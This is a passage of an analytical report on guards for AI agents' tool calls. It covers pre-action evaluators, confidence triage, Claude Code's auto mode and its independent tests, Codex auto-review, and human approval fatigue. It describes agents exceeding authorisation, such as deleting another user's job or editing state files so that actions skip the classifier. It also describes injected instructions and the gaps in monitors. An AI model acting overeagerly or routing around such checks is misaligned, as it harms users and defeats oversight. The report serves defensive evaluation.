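| No guard | 8.0 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 |
| Text-only evaluation | 7.2 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Pre-action evaluation | 5.2 | 13.2 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Pre-action evaluation and plan revision | 4.4 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.1 |

In the main result, the strictest condition cut the rate of unsafe executions from 10.6% to 7.1%, so two thirds of them still happened. The models tested date from early 2026 or before, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current model would misbehave. The comparison between guards is more likely to hold for newer models.

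#### How large was the sample?

Verma and colleagues report 1,600 runs per condition, but their figures imply a smaller sample. Every rate for a single model is a multiple of 0.4%, as it would be with 250 scored scenarios. With 400 scenarios, a rate of 2.4% would be impossible, because nine cases make 2.25% and ten make 2.5%. Probably 250 of the 400 scenarios were unsafe and only those counted. That would make 1,000 runs per condition, with 106, 81, 77 and 71 unsafe executions.

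The reported significance tests fit this reading. In comparisons with no guard, the p-value is 0.060 for text-only evaluation, 0.027 for pre-action evaluation, and 0.007 for pre-action evaluation with plan revision. With 1,600 scored runs, text-only evaluation would have had a p-value of about 0.015 and counted as a significant improvement.

The three guarded conditions did not differ significantly. Pre-action evaluation had four fewer cases per 1,000 than text-only evaluation (p = 0.744), and plan revision removed another six (p = 0.614). The total difference between text-only evaluation and the full system, 81 cases against 71, is also well within what chance would produce. The experiment therefore supports having some guard, but it gives little reason to prefer checking calls to checking text. It also didn't test a guard that checked only some calls, so it cannot show that checking every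 call is better.

#### Differences between models

Pre-action evaluation with plan revision helped some models much more than others. It cut unsafe executions from 24 to 10 for Gemini and nearly halved them for GPT-5.2, but only reduced them from 42 to 35 for GPT-5.3. A good score for text did not guarantee safe actions, since GPT-5.3 had written fewer failing answers than GPT-5.2 in the first experiment but carried out twice as many unsafe calls. Verma and colleagues point out that OpenAI designed GPT-5.3 for coding agents, which may have made it more likely to use tools of every kind.

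Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best when the guard read only its text, with 6 unsafe executions against 17 under pre-action evaluation. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in fifty comparisons, but this is the most striking of several, so the result needs repeating. Verma and colleagues attribute the gap to Claude's reliable refusals, because when it refuses in words, it tends not to make the call. That would explain a low unguarded rate, but Claude's was 8.0%, the same as GPT-5.2's. Something in Claude's text must have exposed calls that pre-action evaluation missed. The two checks might work better together than alone, but the experiment didn't test the combination.

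#### The cost in useful work

Checking calls did not measurably reduce the number of tasks the agents completed. The paper's text gives completion rates of 70.2% without a guard and between 70.8% and 71.3% with one, but a figure caption gives 34–38%. These figures can't describe the same measure, and the paper does not reconcile them, though completion is stable in both sets. If the rates come from the 150 safe scenarios, each condition had 600 relevant runs, so a real loss of four percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

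The false-block rate was 2.2% for pre-action evaluation and 1.7% with plan revision. Agents revised a plan 31 times and never switched to a different unsafe call. This is encouraging, but with so few revisions, the true rate of such switches could still be as high as 9%.

### Accuracy and delay

A guard's delay depends mainly on how much text it generates. Fixed rules generate none. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's guard of the same name, which generates a single token (the unit in which a model produces text) meaning allow or block. Its model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, that writes out its reasons and generates about 195 tokens per call. The slowest guards consult a large model several times. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak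 Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed several of these on simulated household robots, alongside a rule-based guard called AgentSpec.

| Kind of guard | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, simple matching | 0.00 s per task | Wang and colleagues |
| Fixed rules with a signed record of each decision | 53 ms per call (median) | Uchibeke |
| One-token verdict from an efficient model | 57–61 ms per check (90th percentile) | Pal and colleagues |
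| Small model that writes out its reasons | 600 ms per call, or 7.2% of task time | Zheng and colleagues |
| Several calls to a large model | 7.6–22.8 s per task | Wang and colleagues |

The measurements come from different tasks and hardware, so only large differences are meaningful. Uber's figure also leaves out network time. More importantly, Persona Guardrail checks users' requests and the agent's final answers, but not yet the tool calls in between. About 93% of its input is a fixed set of instructions that the system can process once and reuse, so a guard that reads each task's own history of calls would probably be slower.

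A delay of 0.6 seconds per call would hardly matter to a patient whose question needs three or four calls. It would add three minutes to a coding agent's work over 300 calls, which may still be acceptable if the agent runs unattended. Delay is therefore a weak argument against checking every call in high-stakes work, as long as the guard is a rule or a small model.

Accuracy is a harder problem. Persona Guardrail was right in 95.9% of cases on Uber's own benchmark. It let through 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked and blocked 3.6% of the legitimate ones. It performed well because it had a list of what the agent is for. A version with only a list of prohibited behaviour caught 87% of attacks but 14.5% of harmless requests outside the agent's job. For the retailer, this suggests describing the assistant's permitted tasks before trying to list everything that could go wrong.

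StepGuard's accuracy on individual tool calls averaged 84.8% on two test sets. It reached 95.7% where the danger came from injected instructions, but only 73.8% where users themselves asked for harmful things. Its performance in live use followed the same pattern:

- On AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks with injected instructions, successful attacks fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed slightly more legitimate tasks.
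- On AgentDyn, a similar test with more changeable tasks, successful attacks fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, and completion dropped from 73.3% to 66.7%.
- On AgentHarm, where the user is the one asking for harm, the score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks dropped from 70.9% to 52.8%.

The AgentHarm result shows that guards on tool calls can reduce useful work, although Verma and colleagues conclude from their own experiment that they do not. A guard can recognise an injected instruction by comparing it with what the user asked for. That comparison doesn't help when the user may be the source of harm, so the guard has to infer intentions from harmful and harmless requests that may look alike.

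In the robot experiments, the guard that prevented more harm also blocked far more safe instructions. Without a guard, 47.7% of jailbreak attempts led to physical harm in the simulator. RoboSafe, which uses a large model to reason about every movement, reduced this to 5.8% but blocked 91% of safe instructions. AgentSpec's fixed rules blocked only 3.4% of safe instructions but reduced harm only to 35.6%. Rules did far better in Uchibeke's bounty test because it is easier to specify an amount or a recipient in advance than every way to start a kitchen fire.

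### What a check on every call still misses

A guard that checks every call may still lack the information it needs. OSGuard tests this with ordinary requests and no attacker. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took 40 desktop tasks that an agent could already complete and changed the environment to create 45 versions, each with a hidden hazard. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history from a browser that also contains history from other sites. Deleting everything is quicker and literally satisfies the request, but the agent should leave the other sites' history alone.

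The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then added the best guard they had found, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had judged 79.9% of individual actions correctly in a separate test. Unsafe completions fell only to 15, and safe completions stayed at 28. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded without it.

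The guard's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of this result. The guard made no mistakes on actions from ordinary tasks but did much worse on actions from the altered ones. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan conclude that the hazards that mislead an agent are also hard for a guard to recognise. The two models came from different companies, so using a second supplier does not guarantee protection. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 45 tasks, but a well-meaning employee might make the same kinds of mistakes on a cloud server, such as overwriting a file somebody else needs or widening permissions more than necessary.

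Harm can also build up over several calls. Cartagena and Teixeira give the example of a model that queries a list of patients and then a medication database. Neither query breaks a rule, but together they reveal who takes which drug. Cartagena and Teixeira also cite earlier work in which attacks that chained individually harmless calls succeeded more than 90% of the time. A rule that checks one call at a time can't detect such a chain, but a guard that checks the whole history might.

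Other effects occur outside the tool calls that the guard checks. When an agent asks to run a script, the call may contain only the script's name, and everything the script then does happens without another tool call. Uchibeke cites NVIDIA's warning that an application can no longer monitor what happens once control passes to such a process. Uchibeke also says that fixed rules can't prevent unintended side effects of permitted actions. Finding those requires running the action in an isolated copy first or inspecting the result.

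Some of these gaps are easier to close by narrowing the tool than by improving the guard. If the clinic's record tool accepts no patient number and always returns the logged-in user's record, the assistant cannot open someone else's record, whatever it has read or concluded. The guard is then needed mainly for calls whose safety depends on context, such as a request to send part of the record to a relative.

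## When is it enough to check only some cases?

A guard that checks every tool call spends most of its time on harmless ones. If an organisation could recognise the risky calls in advance, it could examine those closely and let the rest run. Verma and colleagues recommend selective pre-action evaluation for balanced deployments and confidence-based triage for high-throughput ones, but they did not compare either method with checking every call.

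The simplest way to choose which calls to check is by type of tool. The retailer could let its assistant look up delivery times unchecked and send every refund to a guard. Such a rule takes almost no effort to apply, and nobody can get an exception by arguing for one. But it ignores context, and even a read-only call can do harm, as when an assistant in a clinic opens the wrong patient's record.

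An organisation can also run a check that uses few resources on every case, and send only the cases that look suspicious to a more resource-intensive check. Confidence-based triage is similar, but it passes on the cases where the evaluator is unsure. If the evaluator is confident that an answer is harmful, the software can block it without a second check.

### Triage with RAIL Guard's confidence scores

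Verma and colleagues sorted the 4,276 answers from their first experiment into four equal groups by the evaluator's confidence in its scores. In the group with the lowest confidence, 26.2% of answers failed, compared with 0.56% in the group with the highest.

Each quarter holds 1,069 answers, so the least confident quarter contains about 280 of the 426 failures and the most confident quarter about 6. The other 140 or so are in the middle two quarters.

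| Answers sent to a fuller check | Share of all answers | Failures included | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident quarter | 25% | about 280 | 66% |
| All except the most confident quarter | 75% | about 420 | 99% |
| All | 100% | 426 | 100% |

Checking only the least confident quarter therefore misses about a third of the failures. Skipping only the most confident quarter misses very few, but it saves just a quarter of the work. If the bulk text service had the same rates and checked only the least confident quarter, it would run 250,000 fuller checks a day and still deliver about 34,000 faulty labels. A shop might accept that for product reviews, but a clinic could not accept it for medical advice.

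A better second check does little to help with this. *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* (2026) analyses systems in which a cheap model handles every query and a costlier one takes over the doubtful ones. Its formula for the share of errors that remain simplifies to

E = (1 − q)(1 − s) + e × u

Here 1 − q is the share of cases the cheap model gets wrong, s is the share of those errors that it passes on, e is the share of all cases passed on, and u is the error rate of the costlier model. RAIL Guard's figures give 1 − q = 0.10, s = 0.66 and e = 0.25. If the costlier model is wrong 5% of the time, E is 0.034 + 0.013, or about 4.7%. A perfect costlier model would only reduce E to 3.4%, because the cheap model doesn't pass on the rest of its errors. The paper also shows that for some combinations of cost and accuracy, no threshold makes the arrangement worthwhile.

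RAIL Guard's figures probably make triage look better than it is. Any evaluator that gives an output a confidence score has already read it and given it a quality score, so an organisation could send the answers with low quality scores for repair. The confidence score is useful as well only if it predicts what a better evaluator would find, and Verma and colleagues do not report whether it does. They count an output as a failure when RAIL Guard itself gives it a low score, and they don't specify whether the confidence estimates came from the quick evaluator or the deep one.

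The two evaluators' scores correlate at only 0.456, so the quick evaluator's confidence may not reliably predict the deep evaluator's result. An organisation that wants to use the quick evaluator for triage should first run both on a few thousand of its own outputs and count how many of those that failed the deep evaluation had received a confident score from the quick one.

### When a confident evaluator is wrong

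Verma and colleagues call their confidence scores well calibrated, but falling failure rates do not show that they are. An evaluator is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right in nine out of ten cases where it reports 90% confidence. According to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), language models that judge other models' work are systematically overconfident.

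The share of errors made with high confidence depends on the evaluator. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines JEV, a judge that returns a decision and its probabilities without any reasoning. When JEV compared pairs of answers, 12–21% of its errors had a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 25–41% for GPT-6. A rule that accepted every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9 would let all of those errors through. On open-ended prose with no reference answer, every language-model judge in the study did little better than chance but remained confident.

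Escalation also achieves little if both judges make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheap and costly judges tend to make mistakes on the same cases. Sending only some cases to the costly judge therefore loses little accuracy, because it would have repeated most of the cheap judge's errors. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, a combination of the two matched the best language-model judge at 17.5% of its cost, though the threshold was chosen in hindsight. On a set of essays by English learners, matching the best judge cost as much as using it on every essay.

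The combination does produce a saving for the clinic, but it offers limited reassurance, because a combination that matches the best judge also misses the errors that judge misses. People can find those errors only by examining a random sample of the cases that the evaluator passed with confidence. If they examine 300 and find no errors, the true error rate among such cases is probably below 1%. At ten seconds a label, the bulk text service could check 300 cases in 50 minutes.

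### A cheap check in front of a costly one

Google and Anthropic both use two-step checks to stop people from misusing their models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The first step is a probe, a small classifier that adds little computation because it reads internal values the model already computes as it processes a prompt. The system passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, classifies those above an upper threshold as attacks, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide.

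When Flash decided the middle 8% of cases, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. A combination that cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash also did better than Flash. Combining them could improve on Flash because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash misjudged.

A probe may be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar kind of input, in which case the prompt never reaches Flash. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, and they had to design new types to cope. Their methods also did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence.

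*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defence against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first classifier can only pass an exchange to a larger one, not refuse it, so a false alarm uses some extra computing but doesn't affect the user. The researchers could therefore set the first classifier to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and it passed on about 10% of traffic.

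This selection does not seem to have made the system much easier to break. Testers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for an earlier system in which one large classifier read everything (two in 226,000). However, they took less time on average to find them than with the earlier system, and the comparison is rough because there were so few vulnerabilities.

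Sending only some cases to the large classifier saved less computation than the overall reduction suggests. Computation fell by a factor of 5.4, but the newer large classifier would have cut it threefold without any screening, so the screening classifier contributed a factor of less than two. Because the screening classifier read everything, it also accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation. Cunningham and colleagues then replaced it with a probe and added another probe to the larger classifier. Computation fell a further eightfold, and the system flagged only 0.05% of production traffic. In a two-step system, most of the savings may depend on how little computation the first step needs.

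### How Claude Code's auto mode selects calls

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for software developers. It edits files and runs commands on the developer's computer, and it originally asked for permission before most of these actions. Anthropic released auto mode, which replaces most of those requests with an automatic check, as a research preview in late March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the software sorts calls:

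- Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do calls that match narrow rules set by the user.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because developers can review them later through version control.
- Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes outside the project.

Users' own rules could easily keep the most dangerous calls from reaching the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of active command-line users had rules that allowed any shell command or any script in a language such as Python. Auto mode suspends such rules while it is on.

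The classifier works in two stages, and at launch Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran both. In the quick stage, the model answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, the reasoning stage reads the same material again and works through the decision in writing. Anthropic tested the quick stage alone and then the two together:

| Test set | Error measured | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
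|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent is overeager when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one example, a user asked the agent to cancel a job. The agent picked the job with the closest matching name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to somebody else.

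The reasoning stage reduces false blocks from about 850 in 10,000 calls to about 40, which makes the system usable. But of the 52 dangerous actions, it also allows roughly five that the quick stage had stopped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. For instance, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

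The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

#### Why the classifier does not read the agent's explanations

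The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier with a plausible excuse, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removes tool results because an attacker's instructions usually enter through them. A separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

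Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan made a similar choice for OSGuard, but Anthropic also tested the alternatives. When the classifier also read the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on the overeager actions. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions users had plainly asked for. Anthropic compared these variants on a small test set and gives no figures for them, so the results are only suggestive.

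Hiding this material means that if the agent deletes a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up.

#### What happens after repeated denials

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user decides. So false blocks usually cause little disruption, because the agent tries something else and the session continues.

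An unattended run has no user to ask, so at launch the software ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still does not run. This avoids abandoning a long task over a few false blocks, but gives the agent more chances to find a harmful action that the classifier will allow. An organisation that runs an agent unattended on its servers should probably set its own limit and stop the run when the agent reaches it.

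### An independent test of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode within weeks of its release. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, covers four routine operations tasks: cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. Each of the 128 prompts makes the user's aim clear but may not specify which objects the agent should touch, how many, or how risky the environment is.

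The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authorisation (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The software never sent 36.8% of the 253 actions to the classifier, because they were file edits inside the project. Among the 160 actions it did send, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

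Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the total counts behind these percentages. Together with the rates for the 160 classified actions, they imply the following breakdown:

| Action | Sent to the classifier | File edits that skipped it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised, blocked | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Unauthorised, allowed | 64 | 51 | 115 |
| Authorised, blocked | 22 | 0 | 22 |
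| Authorised, allowed | 47 | 42 | 89 |
| Total | 160 | 93 | 253 |

Of the 142 unauthorised actions, 51 were edits that the classifier never saw, so the selection rule alone guaranteed a miss rate of at least 36%. If every edit had gone to the same classifier, and it had caught unauthorised edits at the same rate as other unauthorised actions, it would have stopped about 15 more. The overall miss rate would still have been about 70%.

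The agents often edited files because the command they expected was missing. They changed the file that recorded the state of a job or service, which had the same effect as the command. This was most common when they deleted old build files, where auto mode missed 92.9% of unauthorised actions. On a real cluster, the state of a job is rarely stored in a project folder, so the share of actions that skip the classifier could be much lower. The general problem remains, because an agent looks for any route that works and the selection rule covers only the routes its designers expected.

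#### Why the miss rates differ so much

Anthropic's 17% miss rate and the 81.0% from AmPermBench measure different things. Ji and colleagues count actions that never reached the classifier as misses, which explains only the difference between 81.0% and 70.3%. The remaining gap between 70.3% and 17% comes mainly from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected overeager actions that someone had noticed in real work. AmPermBench places authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other and uses vague wording, which tests the classifier's known weakness in deciding what the user consented to.

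Machine Heart also reports that the miss rate fell from 94.4% for tasks concerning a single object to 77.6% for tasks covering a whole group. False blocks rose from 9.2% in low-risk environments to 34.8% in high-risk ones. The classifier seems to have reacted more to signs of danger, such as bulk deletion or a production system, than to whether the user had authorised the action. A precise command aimed at the wrong target shows few of these signs.

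Neither figure measures how often auto mode allows harmful actions in ordinary use, because that also depends on how often agents attempt unauthorised actions. AmPermBench is the better guide for an organisation whose staff give short, vague instructions about shared systems.

### What has changed since the test

Anthropic has since revised the classifier. By August 2026 it could detect whether a repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It was also meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, whatever the user said. Anthropic made these changes partly in response to synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed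 about 2% of those it had previously caught.

Apollo's attacks are more malicious than the ambiguous requests in AmPermBench, so the 7% is no substitute for repeating that test. The newer rules do address AmPermBench's main theme, however. According to Anthropic, a user who wants a blocked action to go ahead must now name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history it will overwrite. The default rules also block the agent from deleting databases and similar resources that it didn't create and the user didn't name. Claude Sonnet 5 has replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the default classifier.

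The selection rule has changed less. Edits inside the project folder still skip the classifier, unless they change a protected file. Under a new rule, the classifier checks changes when the agent commits them to the project's history or uploads them, and blocks that step if they would leak a secret or expose more of a system to the public. This partly makes up for the skipped checks. It works for code that must pass through version control before it has any effect, but not for a file that another program reads straight from the folder.

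The classifier can also misjudge the calls it does check. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked the agent to deploy a project by running a compiled tool. Auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested, but the tool also overwrote a source file. In another case, a database update deleted three tables. Neither effect was visible in the command's text. In Anthropic's own study, auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

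### Selecting by what an action can reach

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has to ask for approval only when it needs to do something its sandbox doesn't allow. The sandbox is a restricted environment in which Codex can read files, edit a permitted folder and run local commands, but has no network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that decides on those requests in place of the user.

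In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other three. The software ends the run after repeated refusals. On synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that came from injected instructions.

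OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer only evaluates actions that need permission to cross the sandbox boundary. If Codex deleted the wrong file in its own folder, the reviewer would not check that action. But the sandbox limits the damage that unreviewed actions can do. A rule that selects actions to check by type of tool does not limit the damage in this way, since an unchecked file edit can affect any system that reads the file.

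This makes the sandbox boundary the better basis for skipping checks, as long as users don't undermine it. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox, which lets almost anything run there.

The retailer can apply the same principle without a sandbox. If it limits order lookups to the logged-in shopper's own orders, those lookups can safely run unchecked. Checking only some calls helps much less with the agent that maintains cloud servers. That agent can read logs and measure load unchecked, but every repair it makes changes a live system, so a guard would still have to check most of the calls that matter.

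## When does a person's approval make an action safer?

When an automatic check can't settle a case, the system can stop and wait for a person. Verma and colleagues recommend human review for high-risk tools in system administration, but they did not test it. Other studies suggest that people stop few dangerous actions when they answer a long series of small requests. Review probably works better when requests are rare and show what the action will do, and when the reviewer knows what the action is for, though there is less experimental evidence for this.

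### Deciding when to ask

A guard that can only allow or block has no good verdict for an action that may be fine but depends on something the guard doesn't know. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, add a third verdict. Their guard sorts each proposed tool call into one of three groups:

- **Execute:** the call only reads data, or makes a small change to a clear target, such as updating one support ticket.
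- **Ask:** a necessary detail is missing, several objects fit the description, nobody has checked the current state, the authority for the action is unclear, or a single action has a large and irreversible effect.
- **Refuse:** the call would leak data, tamper with audit records, steal credentials, harm a named person or disable a service, whatever the user's reasons.

In one example, a user tells an accounting agent to record an $18,000 payment because "some say" a customer will send it today. The call has a valid invoice number and amount, but nobody has confirmed that the payment exists, so the guard asks for confirmation. In another, the user wants to cancel an overdue invoice so that it no longer appears in a report, and the guard refuses.

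For each call, the guard's model assigns a probability to each verdict. If it doesn't refuse the call, it compares the other two:

q = p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask))

The call runs if q is at least a threshold, τ (tau); otherwise the guard asks. Suppose the model gives execute a probability of 0.60, ask 0.30 and refuse 0.10. Then q is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30), or about 0.67. The call runs if the threshold is 0.50, but the guard asks if it is 0.78. An organisation can change the threshold without retraining the model, and the change doesn't affect refusals.

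With a higher threshold, the guard stops to ask about more calls that should simply have run, but it runs fewer calls that a person should have seen first.

Chen and colleagues define three settings. The autonomous setting uses a low threshold and keeps needless questions to 5% or less of the calls that should run. The conservative setting uses a high threshold and keeps failures to ask to 5% or less of the calls that need a question. The balanced setting minimises the sum of the two rates. On the main test set, its threshold was 0.68, which gave 5.05% needless questions and 4.96% failures to ask. The balanced setting therefore met the conservative limit and missed the autonomous limit by 0.05 percentage points, so the limits alone barely distinguish the three settings.

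The threshold that best balanced missed questions against needless ones was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for support tickets. But this balance treats both errors as equally bad, which few organisations would. If a missed question is k times as bad as a needless one, and the guard's probabilities are well calibrated, the threshold that minimises expected harm is k / (k + 1). A threshold of 0.78 then suits a service where a missed question is about three and a half times as bad. A clinic that considered it twenty times as bad would need a threshold of about 0.95.

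The guard can also take a user's standing preferences into account. In one test case, an agent proposed to create a public link to a document with no password or expiry date. The guard asked the user first when their profile required a password and an expiry date, but let the same call run when the profile had already cleared that document for outside readers.

#### How reliable is the decision to ask?

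Chen and colleagues tested their guard, a 4-billion-parameter model called Safety Sentry, on 1,436 calls. Two language models had labelled the calls using a fixed set of rules, and the researchers settled disagreements and audited the whole test set. Safety Sentry chose the right verdict for 91.0% of the calls, compared with 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.7. However, part of the difference comes from familiarity with the rules, because the researchers had trained Safety Sentry on 7,767 examples labelled under them, while the other models received only a short prompt.

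Safety Sentry's lead over Claude shrank from 18 points to 4.5 on an email service that was absent from the training data. Safety Sentry asked needlessly about 16.5% of the calls that should have run, and failed to ask about 7.7% of those that needed a question. Failures to ask ranged from 5.5% to 14.7% across the agents whose calls it checked. An organisation should expect error rates above 5% on its own systems.

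Even with an error rate of 5%, most of the guard's questions would be needless in ordinary use. A third of the test calls needed a question, but a far larger share of real agents' calls are routine. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, of which 10 need a question. At the balanced setting, the guard would ask about 9 or 10 of those calls and roughly 50 of the other 990. Five out of six questions would be needless, and the person answering them would soon learn that approving is almost always right.

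### How well people notice a dangerous command

Anthropic has measured what happens when people answer many such requests. It published the results in August 2026, as it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment made for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

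The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The share of dangerous commands the testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Since people and classifiers might notice different things, an organisation may hope to gain by using both. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked 6 commands that the classifier allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

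| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, and chance alone would rarely produce as few as 6. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

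Whether the person or the classifier makes the final decision matters even more. If the testers could have overruled the classifier, and had judged its blocks as they judged ordinary prompts, they would have let through 800 of the 937 commands it stopped. In practice, people would see blocks less often than ordinary prompts, and each block would come with a reason, so they would probably take more care, though the experiment doesn't show how much more.

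#### Limits of the experiment

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the design favoured the classifier. The testers worked on an artificial project, so they had nothing of their own to lose and knew little about what each command was for. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and classifiers recognise obvious danger most easily. Auto mode did much worse in the independent test by Ji and colleagues, where the dangerous actions usually looked ordinary but did not match what the user had authorised.

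Anthropic gives no false-block rate for either the people or the classifier in this experiment. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode's low false-block rate on real calls at launch makes that less of a worry, but a complete comparison would measure both missed dangers and false blocks on the same commands. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session, so some of the decline from 17% to 5% could reflect differences between testers with short and long sessions.

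These problems probably explain only part of the gap between 13.6% and 89%. A professional tester who read a clearly dangerous command should usually have recognised the danger, even in an unfamiliar project.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that used manual approval with ones that used auto mode. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, scoring how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that was as serious as damage to a production system and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

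This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode. Developers may keep manual approval on because their work is more dangerous, and their sessions would then contain more harm however well they reviewed the actions. The sample also included only flagged sessions from users who let Anthropic use their data, so the percentages don't describe Claude Code sessions in general.

### Automation bias and alert fatigue in medicine

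Medical researchers have studied similar failures for decades. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Alert fatigue is a loss of attention as warnings accumulate. In a 2012 review of 74 studies, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% compared with having no advice.

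Experience only partly protects against automation bias. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

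In a small randomised trial reported in 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all been trained to use AI, six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who received unaltered advice.

In a 2017 study of alert fatigue, Ancker and colleagues analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during the same patient visit. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders also have more complicated problems, so the number of reminders may not be the only cause.

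The clinic's staff would face both effects if they had to approve the AI assistant's answers one by one. A well-written answer is easy to agree with, and most answers would deserve approval. None of these studies tested doctors approving an agent's tool calls, but they make Anthropic's result easier to believe because experts fail in the same kinds of ways in their own work.

### How extra questions can reduce safety

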